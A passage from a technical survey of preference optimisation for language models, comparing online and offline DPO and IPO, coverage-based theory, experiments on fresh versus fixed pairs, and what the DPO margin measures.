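Calandriello and colleagues study identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error. On fresh pairs, IPO's expected update is exactly the self-play update, in which the policy maximises its win rate against a frozen copy of itself minus a KL penalty. For DPO, the match with win rate holds only while the policy and reference are the same. The size of this difference can be seen in the toy prompt from the previous section, where the reference gives A a probability of 40%, A wins 73% of comparisons with B, and $\beta = 0.5$.

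| Update on fresh pairs | Factor on $g_1 - g_2$ | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the shared objective | $(\Delta r - m)/2$ | 83% |
| Online DPO | $\beta\,(P - \sigma(m))$ | 83% |
| Online IPO | proportional to $P - \tfrac12 - m$ | 51% |

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that a lower DPO loss does not always mean a higher win rate, even when all the pairs are fresh. In the toy case, the optimal policy has a loss of 0.66 and beats the reference 60% of the time. A policy that always answers A beats it 64% of the time but has a higher loss, 0.69, because every pair it generates is A against A, and no classifier can do better than chance on those pairs. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate rather than loss.

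Some differences from PPO remain even at $s = 1$. PPO uses the size of the score gap, while DPO usually uses only which response won. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticises online AI feedback on this point and trains on AI reward scores instead. A smaller change would be to use the judge's probability as $P$ in the update, which removes the noise of sampling a label without changing the expected step. GRPO can also lose the size of the gap. In a group of two, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1 whatever the gap.

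DPO uses the other response in the pair as its baseline instead of a value model. It gives every token in a response the same weight, whereas PPO can credit individual tokens. Using both responses in each update can also reduce noise, but this is not guaranteed. Calandriello and colleagues prove that it does for a simplified IPO-style update, under a condition on how the two responses' gradients correlate.

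In PPO the KL penalty is part of the reward, and in DPO the margin does its work. On fresh pairs the correspondence is good: the $-m$ term in the policy gradient above averages to exactly $-\beta$ times the gradient of the KL divergence, and DPO has a bounded version of it. Once $\sigma(m)$ exceeds $P$, the update pushes back toward the reference. At that balance point the log-probability difference has changed by $m/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means less movement. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has this backwards, associating a large $\beta$ with aggressive movement.)

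The push back toward the reference disappears when the higher-scoring response always wins, as it does under best-versus-worst selection. Refreshing the reference at every update weakens the restraint on the policy further, because the margin is then zero at the start of each step and nothing holds the policy near its starting checkpoint.

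## When fresh pairs beat a fixed dataset

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can represent any distribution, online and offline DPO have the same optimum. Any advantage of fresh pairs must therefore come from the limits of real runs, which have a limited number of pairs, a policy that cannot represent every distribution, and a judge that makes mistakes. Experiments only partly separate these causes, and in some of them the fixed dataset gives better results.

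### How each batch improves the next

Comparing two responses that a good policy would never give is of little use for training. Kim and colleagues build a theory of on-policy DPO on this observation. They describe each response by $d$ numerical features and consider only policies obtained by multiplying the starting policy's probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of those features. Training then means finding the target policy's weights, which lie within distance $R$ of the starting weights.

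The number of pairs this takes depends on a coverage coefficient $C$, which compares how much the features vary among the target's responses with how much they vary among the sampled ones. A value of 1 is as good as sampling from the target, and larger values are worse. If the target gives ten responses equal probability but the starting policy gives one of them 94%, then 88% of the pairs the policy generates contain that response twice and provide no comparison. Only about one pair in 280 is drawn entirely from the other nine.

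Suppose a round of iterative DPO starts with the policy at distance $r_k$ from the target and uses $n$ fresh pairs. With high probability, the new policy's distance from the target satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2 \le \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}.$$

Here $C(r)$ is the largest coefficient among policies within distance $r$ of the target, and $A$ combines constants and a logarithm. Since $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$, it falls towards 1 as the policy approaches the target. A batch of the same size therefore gives a smaller error in the next round.

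We can see how fast this works in the worst case, $C(r) = e^{2r}$, with $A = 1$, a starting distance of 3 and 1,000 pairs per round.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 3.6 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 1.1 | 0.034 |

Three rounds use 3,000 pairs, whereas a learner that draws every pair from the starting policy keeps a coefficient of 403 and needs about 358,000 pairs for the same guarantee. Nearly all of the reduction comes from replacing the sampler once, after the first batch. But the improvement begins only if the batches are large enough. With 40 pairs per round, the bound after the first round is 3.2, which is no improvement on the starting distance.

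In general, to get within $\varepsilon$ of the target, the offline learner needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, where $C$ is now the coverage coefficient at distance $R$. On-policy DPO needs about $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, whichever is larger, ignoring other logarithmic factors. Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation, but that describes only the factor multiplying $C$. On-policy DPO still has a $1/\varepsilon^2$ term, which doesn't depend on $C$, so at very high precision the reduction in pairs levels off at a factor of roughly $C/R^2$.

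The theorem relies on strong assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the judge supplies them with exactly those probabilities. With a flawed judge, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead.
- The target is one of the allowed policies, and the trainer finds the exact minimum of each batch's loss.
- The target's own responses vary in every feature direction, and coverage worsens in a regular way with distance from the target.
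- Each batch exceeds a threshold proportional to $C$. With $\beta = 1/R$, the constants in the proof put this threshold on the order of $2{,}800\,d^2C$ pairs, so the theorem is no guide to practical batch sizes.

The offline bound is also a worst case, and it applies to pairs drawn from the starting policy. For pairs from another model, that model's coverage coefficient replaces $C$ and may be much better.

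Kim and colleagues' experiments agree with the direction of the theory. On a summarisation task with Pythia-1.4B, they compared five rounds of on-policy DPO with five passes over the pairs from the first round. On-policy training kept improving, while offline training levelled off and declined after its first pass. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three on-policy rounds raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. Three offline passes raised it to 41.3%, which is about two thirds of the gain from three on-policy rounds and more than the gain from the first round.

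These runs do not isolate the effect of coverage. On the summarisation task, on-policy training used five times as many distinct pairs as offline training, whereas the theorem compares learners by their total number of pairs. The reward model also labelled pairs on that task by score, with no Bradley-Terry randomness.

### Tests at equal KL

In an earlier paper, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (May 2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues tried to rule out explanations for the gap one at a time. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model instead of human raters to relabel four public datasets. They trained the offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they first used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled the policy's own samples. Both policies used IPO, the squared-error variant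 of DPO, so the experiments compare online and offline sampling without using DPO's or PPO's loss.

At equal KL from the starting checkpoint, online training generally had a higher win rate against a fixed baseline than offline training, and its peak win rate was higher on all four tasks. The gap in peak win rate was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for chat and harmlessness. Offline training had the benefit of a hyperparameter search, while online training used one fixed setting. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that offline DPO performed worse than online DPO. Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations.

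| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Train offline on the online run's pairs, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on chat |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the final online policy | Win rate only slightly above the starting policy's |
| Offline policies classify pairs less accurately | Compare classification accuracy with win rate | Almost no correlation |
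| The contrastive loss is at fault | Train only on the winning response | Gap remained, except on chat |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with up to 11 billion parameters | Gap shrank slowly |

The third test had a mixed result. The preference model was the better classifier, with 70% to 90% accuracy on its training pairs, while an offline policy of the same size reached about 70% at best. But a policy's accuracy did not predict the quality of its responses. Online policies scored around chance on the original pairs and still wrote better answers than offline policies.

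The shuffling test matters most for the coverage theory. Replaying the online run's pairs in their original order reproduces the run exactly, so any drop in performance from shuffling is due to order alone. In Kim and colleagues' theory, order should hardly matter, because the training loss is convex, its exact minimum does not depend on the order of the pairs, and the shuffled data include the late batches with the best coverage. A real network takes small gradient steps and cannot fit every pair, so it can reach a different solution.

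Shuffled data did nearly as well as online training on the chat task, and also when the loss trained only on winning responses. On two of three tasks, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed as policies got larger, which suggests that the theory may describe large models better than the 770-million-parameter policies used in most of these runs.

In the second test, samples from a well-trained policy made a poor offline dataset for a policy starting from the original checkpoint. This result also fits the theory poorly. Under the theory, those samples should be close to ideal because the well-trained policy is near the target, unless its responses have become too similar.

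Tang and colleagues found that a fixed dataset did work better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting checkpoint, or from something close to it, than when both came from later policies. A wider difference in quality was not enough, because pairing responses from steps 800 and 4,000 of the online run also did badly. Apparently the policy learns most from responses it might currently give. The responses need not match the current policy exactly, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with semi-online training.

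### Judging may be easier than generating

In Kim and colleagues' theory, every label comes fresh from the true source of preferences. In both Tang and colleagues' and Swamy and colleagues' experiments, however, the judge learned from the same preference pairs available to the offline policy. The coverage theorem therefore describes how quickly a policy learns what its judge prefers, but does not explain why a learned judge should be better than the data it was trained on. Swamy and colleagues argue that this is because judging is easier to learn than writing.

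The experiments used a summarisation task, with GPT-4o comparing each model's summaries with human-written ones. The "online" runs sampled 25 responses per prompt from a fixed checkpoint, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked responses.

| Training of Pythia-1.4B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% |
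| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% |
| DPO on samples from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% |
| Offline DPO, then DPO on samples from the result | 59.3% |

Training on one round of samples from the starting model beat offline DPO by 6.4 points, with the same loss and number of gradient steps. The sampler stayed fixed during that round, so an improving sampler cannot explain the gain. The gain could come from the reward model's labels, from training on the policy's own responses, or from pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of 25 samples, which widens the score gap. For Pythia-2.8B, the run that began with offline DPO reached 59.4%, slightly below the 60.8% of the run that sampled from the fine-tuned model.

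Swamy and colleagues argue that judging summaries is simple. As evidence, they had reward models of different sizes pick the best of up to 25 samples. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. Their account also implies that fresh samples should stop helping on tasks where judging is as hard as generating, and they constructed two such tasks.

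In the first task, the model wrote two-word summaries, which required almost no planning. Another round of training on the policy's own samples raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second task, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, against a human summary that neither the policy nor the reward model could see. Judging an output by this reward requires knowing the hidden summary, and a model that knew it could simply copy it. Training on fresh samples gave a score of 0.352, almost the same as the 0.354 from offline DPO.

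The results matched the predictions, but they also have other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. In the ROUGE-L task, the original pairs already came from the policy, and the hidden summary makes it hard to train a good judge. Guo and colleagues had already shown, using judges of different sizes, that a poor judge can cancel the benefit of fresh samples. Swamy and colleagues make a good case that the judge matters, but these two tests do not rule out coverage as the explanation.

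### How often each pair appears

A fixed dataset can also mislead DPO even when it includes every response and labels are unlimited. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example with one prompt and three responses, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising the first response's probability relative to the third therefore lowers the second's probability relative to the third by the same factor, even though the second has the highest reward.

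DPO chooses $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(m_{ij})\big),$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the data compare responses $i$ and $j$, $P_{ij}$ is the true probability that $i$ wins, and $m_{ij}$ is the implicit reward margin. If one value of $\theta$ could match every win probability, the counts would not matter. Since no value can, the most frequent comparison dominates the fit.

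Suppose the dataset contains 5 comparisons of the first response with the second, 5 of the second with the third, and 50 of the first with the third. The first response beats the third in 73% of their comparisons, so DPO raises $\theta$, and the second response's probability falls. The table gives the results for $\beta = 1$.

| Pairs used for training | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 0 | Mean reward |
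|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Fixed, with counts 5, 5 and 50 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| Fixed, with equal counts | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| Fresh pairs until the updates balance | 11% | 63% | 26% | 1.36 |
| Best this policy can do on the shared objective | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

With the unbalanced counts, DPO ranks the first response above the second and ends with a lower mean reward than it started with. More labels in the same proportions would not help. Better coverage would not help either, because the starting policy already gives every response a probability of one third. In their theory, Kim and colleagues assume that the policy can match the target, which rules out this failure.

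Fresh pairs help here because the policy determines how often each comparison appears. At the start, it draws all three comparisons equally often, which is enough to get the ranking right. As the second response becomes more common, more of the pairs include it, and the policy moves close to the best it can do. However, fresh sampling does not always help a restricted policy. In Shi and colleagues' construction, online DPO gains nothing over ordinary DPO.

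The comparisons in public preference datasets are not chosen to suit any particular policy, so some distortion of this kind is likely. The example has only one parameter, so it is unclear how large the distortion is for a model with billions.

### When other models' pairs work better

The clearest evidence against always using fresh pairs comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained three models for two rounds each, taking each round's pairs either from the current policy or from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from several other language models. The same small preference model labelled both kinds of pairs. The reference was the checkpoint at the start of each round, and $\beta$ was 0.01, a very weak penalty.

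The table shows the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points, from one more round of training. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the preference model favoured the current policy's responses over those in UltraFeedback.

| Model | Previous round | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs | Policy's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | +3.14 | +9.45 | 0.62 |
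| | off-policy | +0.10 | +12.84 | 0.66 |
| | on-policy | +2.32 | +10.48 | 0.69 |
| Zephyr-7B | none | +12.65 | +5.58 | 0.40 |
| | off-policy | +3.00 | +12.51 | 0.66 |
| | on-policy | +8.52 | +5.46 | 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | none | +0.16 | −1.60 | 0.23 |
| | off-policy | +0.47 | −1.05 | 0.25 |
| | on-policy | +1.52 | +1.34 | 0.23 |

Llama-3, which had already been through preference training before the experiment, gained far more from its own responses than from the other models'. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, gained more than twice as much from the other models' responses in the first round, but more from its own after that. Phi-2, the smallest model, got worse in its first round on its own responses. But a win rate near 5% on 805 prompts has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points, so its results mainly show that neither kind of pair helped much.

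Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. In the first, preference injection, the policy rarely produces good responses and needs diverse pairs to learn what good ones look like. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it benefits more from high-quality pairs. They place the policy in the first stage if the share of wins in the last column is below one half, and in the second if it is above. Their rule is to use the fixed dataset in the first stage and the policy's own responses in the second. This rule picks the better source in eight of the nine rows, and in all six further cases with two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B.

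The exception is Zephyr after an on-policy round. Its share was 0.58, but off-policy pairs still helped more. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's own responses, which GPT-4 preferred to UltraFeedback's in only 46% of comparisons after correcting for length. But the rule also compares quality, so this explanation amounts to a disagreement between GPT-4 and the preference model. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that a policy can be in either stage depending on the fixed dataset and the preference model. The rule therefore amounts to training on whichever responses the preference model rates higher.

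The coverage account explains most of the same rows. Its offline bound applies to pairs from the starting policy, but UltraFeedback's responses come from other models, some of them much stronger than Zephyr or Phi-2. These responses may cover the target far better than a weak policy's own samples. Once training has moved Zephyr closer to the target, its own samples become more informative than UltraFeedback's. A policy with very poor coverage may also need a larger batch than the one used for on-policy training to make any progress, which would fit Phi-2.

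One further dataset helps to separate the two accounts. Sun and colleagues generated pairs with Llama-3 and used them to train Zephyr. These responses were off-policy for Zephyr and better than UltraFeedback's chosen ones, winning 59% of comparisons. In the first round they raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, about the same as its own responses and less than half as much as UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, against 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. (Without length control, the two final win rates were almost equal, at 37.0% and 36.9%.)

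The first-round result favours the two-stage account. Llama-3's responses should be closer to the target than Zephyr's, so coverage would seem to predict a large gain. The result does not cleanly refute the coverage account, because the coverage coefficient also depends on how much the responses vary, and two similar answers from a single model provide little information. But together with the failure of late online samples in Tang and colleagues' experiments, it suggests that good responses are not enough to make a good training pair.

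Diversity is not firmly established as the cause either. Sun and colleagues measure it as the difference between the model's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses during training, which is closer to a margin than to diversity in the usual sense. A simpler possible explanation is that the on-policy and Llama-3 pairs had too little contrast in quality. Each UltraFeedback pair contains the highest-rated of four responses, usually from different models, and a random one of the other three. The on-policy and Llama-3 pairs contain just two samples from one model, so their score gaps are probably much narrower. Taking the best and worst of more samples might have made Zephyr's own responses more useful in the first round. Sun and colleagues' main experiments do not separate these two explanations.

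### Getting more from fixed data

Several of these results suggest ways for data prepared in advance to provide some of the benefit of fresh sampling. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed set of prompts and responses. They choose the fixed set before training so that its comparisons vary in every feature direction. In theory, two rounds of about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs each are then enough, regardless of the coverage coefficient. Choosing the fixed set is difficult because it requires solving an optimisation problem over every possible response to every prompt. Their language-model experiments do not include the scheme.

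*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* changes the loss instead. Its method, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty confines the offsets to directions that would not change the policy that RLHF finds, at least near the starting checkpoint. The offsets can then absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, so fitting the most common pairs no longer distorts the policy.

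Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. A gain as large as AuxDPO's may partly reflect better answer formatting. The reported comparisons are with other offline losses, so they do not show how much of the advantage of fresh pairs AuxDPO recovers.

A simpler option is to train on the fixed dataset first and switch to fresh pairs later. This gave Zephyr its best result, a win rate of 33.3%, against 23.8% after two off-policy rounds and 19.2% after two on-policy rounds. For Llama-3, the same order reached 40.6%, below the 44.5% from using its own responses throughout. Sun and colleagues' check for when to switch needs samples on only 2,000 prompts, and they estimate that it takes the equivalent of 3.2% of one training pass.

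## What the margin between chosen and rejected responses measures

Papers on preference training use "margin" for at least three quantities. The first is the raw difference between the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, which Sun and colleagues use as a measure of diversity. The second is the implicit reward margin in the DPO loss, which is β times the amount by which that difference exceeds the reference policy's. The third is the gap between the scores a reward model gives the two responses, which does not depend on the policy.

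### When the three quantities disagree

Let $d_\theta = \log\pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)$ be the raw difference under the policy, and $d_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference. The implicit reward margin is then

$$m_\theta = \beta\,(d_\theta - d_{\text{ref}}).$$

The two pairs below, with $\beta = 0.1$, show how far the three quantities can diverge.

| | Raw difference, reference | Raw difference, policy | Implicit reward margin | Score gap |
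|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | −10 | −4 | +0.6 | 3.0 |
| Pair 2 | +8 | +3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

For pair 1, the policy is 55 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. The margin is positive because the reference was 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected response. For pair 2, the policy is 20 times as likely to write the chosen response, but the margin is negative, so DPO treats the pair as misranked. The margin equals the score gap only at the optimum of the shared objective, where the raw differences would be +20 and +10.

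A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so raw differences of this size are normal, and longer responses have lower log-probabilities whatever their quality. Subtracting the reference model's difference removes much of the effect of length.

The disagreement also appears in real data. *Less is More* (2025) reports almost no correlation between implicit margins and an independent reward model's score gaps on four datasets. The implicit margins came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO on only 2,000 random pairs. Implicit margins from different models correlated strongly with one another, so noise alone does not explain the disagreement. Perhaps briefly trained policies pick up the same superficial preferences, such as favoring responses of a certain length, before they learn what the reward model scores.

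### The same margin from opposite changes

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and the rejected response's by 25. The margin is then $0.1 \times (-5 + 25) = 2$, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127 even though the chosen response has become about 148 times less likely.

Another policy could raise the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and lower the rejected response's by 15. It would have the same margin, loss and gradient weight, but the chosen response would be 148 times more likely. The DPO loss has no term that favours this policy over the other.

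Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the same pattern in Pythia-410M, a small language model, which they trained on a public dataset of dialogue preferences. Their method, Gate-DPO, reduces how strongly training lowers the probability of rejected responses that are already very unlikely. The table gives changes in natural-log units, without the factor β.

| Loss | Change in chosen minus rejected | Change in chosen |
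|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 |

DPO produced the largest margin between chosen and rejected responses, while making the chosen ones roughly 150,000 times less likely. IPO and Gate-DPO produced equal margins, but only Gate-DPO made the chosen responses more likely.

### Hard and soft labels

A hard label records only which response won. For a pair with one hard label, the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ falls with every increase in $m$, so no finite margin is optimal. A soft label instead gives the probability $P$ that the chosen response wins, and the loss becomes

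$$-P\log\sigma(m) - (1-P)\log\sigma(-m).$$

The derivative of the expected DPO loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $\sigma(m) - P$, where $P$ is the win probability. The loss is smallest where this derivative is zero, at $m = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$, so the best margin is 1 for a win probability of 73%, 2.9 for 95% and 4.6 for 99%. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimal policy when preferences are probabilities and every response has some chance of appearing in a pair.

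With few labels per pair, uncertain preferences can look certain. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response that people prefer to another 80% of the time. If three people judge the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose that response. If they do, the policy that best fits their labels never writes the other response, whatever the value of β.

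*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can adjust each response separately. Every global minimum then has infinite margins, and β affects only how fast training approaches them. Under the same assumptions, the margin grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of training time, so reaching a margin of 5 takes about 18 times as long as reaching 2. Real runs stop at a finite margin, which depends as much on the length of training as on the strength of the preference.

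In principle, reward models have the same problem, since they train on the same labels with the same loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice reward models underfit these labels, partly because developers regularise them. This keeps the reward scores finite, so the best policy PPO can reach stays a finite distance from the reference policy.

There are several ways to give DPO a finite target:

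- Conservative DPO, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes, uses the soft-label loss above. A reward model can supply $P$ as $\sigma$ of the score gap.
- Fisch and colleagues train the implicit margin to match the score gap, using a squared error. In their experiments, this performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data.
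- IPO also uses a squared error, but as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, its target is a margin of 0.5 for every hard-labelled pair. It therefore pushes too hard on near-ties and too little on clear wins.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reviews losses that subtract a fixed amount $\gamma$ from the margin $m$. This does not solve the problem, because the loss $-\log\sigma(m-\gamma)$ still decreases as $m$ grows, however large $m$ already is. The subtraction only lets the pair keep more of its gradient weight until $m$ passes $\gamma$.

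Even exact preference probabilities may not fit any set of margins. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1 for each pair. Margins add, so A's margin over C has to be 2, which implies a win rate of 88%. If A beats C only 73% of the time, and the three pairs are equally common, DPO's fitted win rates are 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this inconsistency and shows that a larger model cannot remove it.

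### Score gaps of 0.1 and 5

A score gap of 0.1 between two responses means the higher-scoring one should win 52.5% of comparisons, and a gap of 5 means it should win 99.3%. If the reward model always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen, standard DPO treats both pairs identically.

In PPO, a wider reward gap produces a larger update. If the policy generates both responses equally often and the value model is accurate, the advantages are ±0.05 for the narrow gap and ±2.5 for the wide one, so the update for the wide gap is 50 times as large. Many implementations rescale advantages across a batch, but this preserves their relative sizes.

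DPO recovers some of this information if the judge samples its labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. At a margin of zero, the average update is proportional to $P - \tfrac12$, which is 0.025 for the narrow gap and 0.493 for the wide one. The average update is therefore about 20 times larger for the wide gap, but individual updates on the narrow pair are mostly noise.

### What the reference does to a fresh pair

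The margin of a fresh pair depends on which reference the trainer uses. With a fixed reference, it measures how much the policy has shifted toward the chosen response, relative to the rejected one, since training began. If the trainer has just copied the policy to the reference, the margin is zero for every pair.

In the toy prompt with $\beta = 0.5$, online DPO settles at 83% A, where A's margin over B is 1. Refreshing the reference at this point resets the margin to zero, so the policy moves toward A again. If each round runs to its optimum, A's probability reaches 97% after the second round and 99.6% after the third. Running $k$ such rounds has the same effect as running one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$.

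*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a simplified model in which each response is a number drawn from a normal distribution. When the reference model is refreshed, the policy's average response converges to the ideal one and the spread of its responses shrinks to zero.

A fixed reference can cause the opposite problem. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) considers chosen responses that the reference would almost never write. If training has raised such a response's log-probability by 60 and left the rejected one unchanged, the margin is 6 at $\beta = 0.1$ and the gradient weight is 0.002, so the pair contributes almost nothing to further training. Margins in training logs are therefore not comparable between runs that refresh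 the reference on different schedules.

### How selection widens the score gap

If scores are normally distributed, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is 1.13 standard deviations with two samples, 2.85 with eight and 3.53 with 16, so each doubling of the number of samples widens the gap by less than the one before.

These gaps are multiples of the standard deviation, so they shrink as the policy's responses become more alike. If the standard deviation halves, the trainer needs more than 250 samples per prompt to get the same gap that eight samples gave before.

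*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) reports a much larger fall in the margin during iterative DPO. In the paper's baseline, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the responses, scored them itself, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Over four rounds, the gap in GPT-4o-mini scores between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar. The paper proves that the DPO gradient vanishes as these representations converge.

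One remedy for chosen and rejected responses becoming too similar is to take the rejected response from the starting model if it scores lower, and the chosen response from a temporarily trained successor if it scores higher. With similar computation, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.7% to 29.4%. But similarity may not fully explain the smaller gap between responses. The policy also judged its own answers, so the gap measured by GPT-4o-mini would also shrink if the policy had become worse at ranking them.

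### Which pairs teach most

DPO generally works better on pairs with wide score gaps. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), an image generator produced four images per prompt, which form six pairs. The generator learned faster and ended with better results when DPO used only the widest-gap pair than when it used all six. It did worst with the narrowest-gap pair. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on language models, even the narrow-gap pairings that did poorly never left a model worse than its starting checkpoint.

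A wide gap is less useful if the responses also differ in many irrelevant ways. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose the distance-calibrated reward margin, which divides the score gap by a measure of how different the responses are:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}.$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the score gap, $e$ is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A correction that changes 20 tokens, with $p = 5$ and a score gap of 1, has a DCRM about 12 times that of two unrelated answers with $e = 400$, $p = 100$ and a score gap of 2.

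Huang and Goyal trained three small models on pairs from several sources and compared each dataset's average DCRM with the resulting gain on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone. Edit distance and log-probability difference had correlations of −0.51 and −0.55 with the gain, so datasets with more similar responses tended to have larger gains.

With LLaMA-3.2-1B's own responses, using DCRM to choose pairs from an existing pool of five responses per prompt raised the length-controlled win rate to 24.8%, from 22.8% under best-versus-worst selection. With LLaMA-2-7B's responses, the win rate barely changed, from 22.36% to 22.41%. Removing the score gap from the formula cut LLaMA-2's result to 14.8%. Removing edit distance raised it to 24.0% but lowered the model's score on another benchmark. The score gap clearly matters, but the evidence for using edit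 distance is weaker.

Training on irrelevant differences between responses can make a model worse. In one dataset, Huang and Goyal always marked the response from the stronger of two other models as chosen, without scoring individual responses. The chosen responses contained more emojis, and the trained models copied such features. LLaMA-3.2's win rate fell from 14.2% before training to 10.3%. Training on the same pairs with labels from a reward model raised it to 20.0%.

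Theoretical results conflict on how probable the two responses should be. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) concludes that DPO converges fastest on pairs where the better response has a much higher reward and a much higher probability under the current policy. DCRM, however, penalises large probability differences in either direction. DPO's gradient gives more weight to pairs that the margin misranks, whereas *FocalPO* (2025) gives them less weight, citing evidence that DPO seldom corrects them.

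These results can be reconciled if a pair's value changes during training. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that it does, treating value as a property of the model and training set-up as well as the data. In Kim, Bai and colleagues' simplified model, the best of $K$ samples is paired with another random sample. When the policy is far from the ideal answer, this pairing increases both the possible size of the gradient and the curvature of the loss, which speeds up learning. When the policy is close, the curvature is at most three quarters of what two random samples give.

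### Margins as a guide to output quality

A low DPO loss does limit how often the margin has the wrong sign. The sign is right when training has shifted the odds toward the response people prefer. Wills and colleagues prove that this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the excess of the average loss over its minimum. The bound is loose, since an excess of 0.02 still allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points. It also covers only shifts in relative odds, and Tang and colleagues had already found that accuracy on preference pairs hardly predicts the quality of a policy's responses.

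Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested whether the final margin predicts other abilities. The experiment trained three 7-billion-parameter models with 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1, for 200 updates each on batches of four pairs. Fourteen short test items then measured whether each model gave correct answers a higher log-probability than incorrect ones. (Pollanen describes a larger β as stronger pressure to fit preferences. In the loss, a larger β means that a given margin requires less movement from the reference.)

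For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the final DPO margin and performance on logic was −0.91. For Mistral-7B it was +0.27 on logic, but −0.70 on output format and −0.64 on questions with negation. Choosing the run with the largest margin would therefore often give a worse model on these tests.

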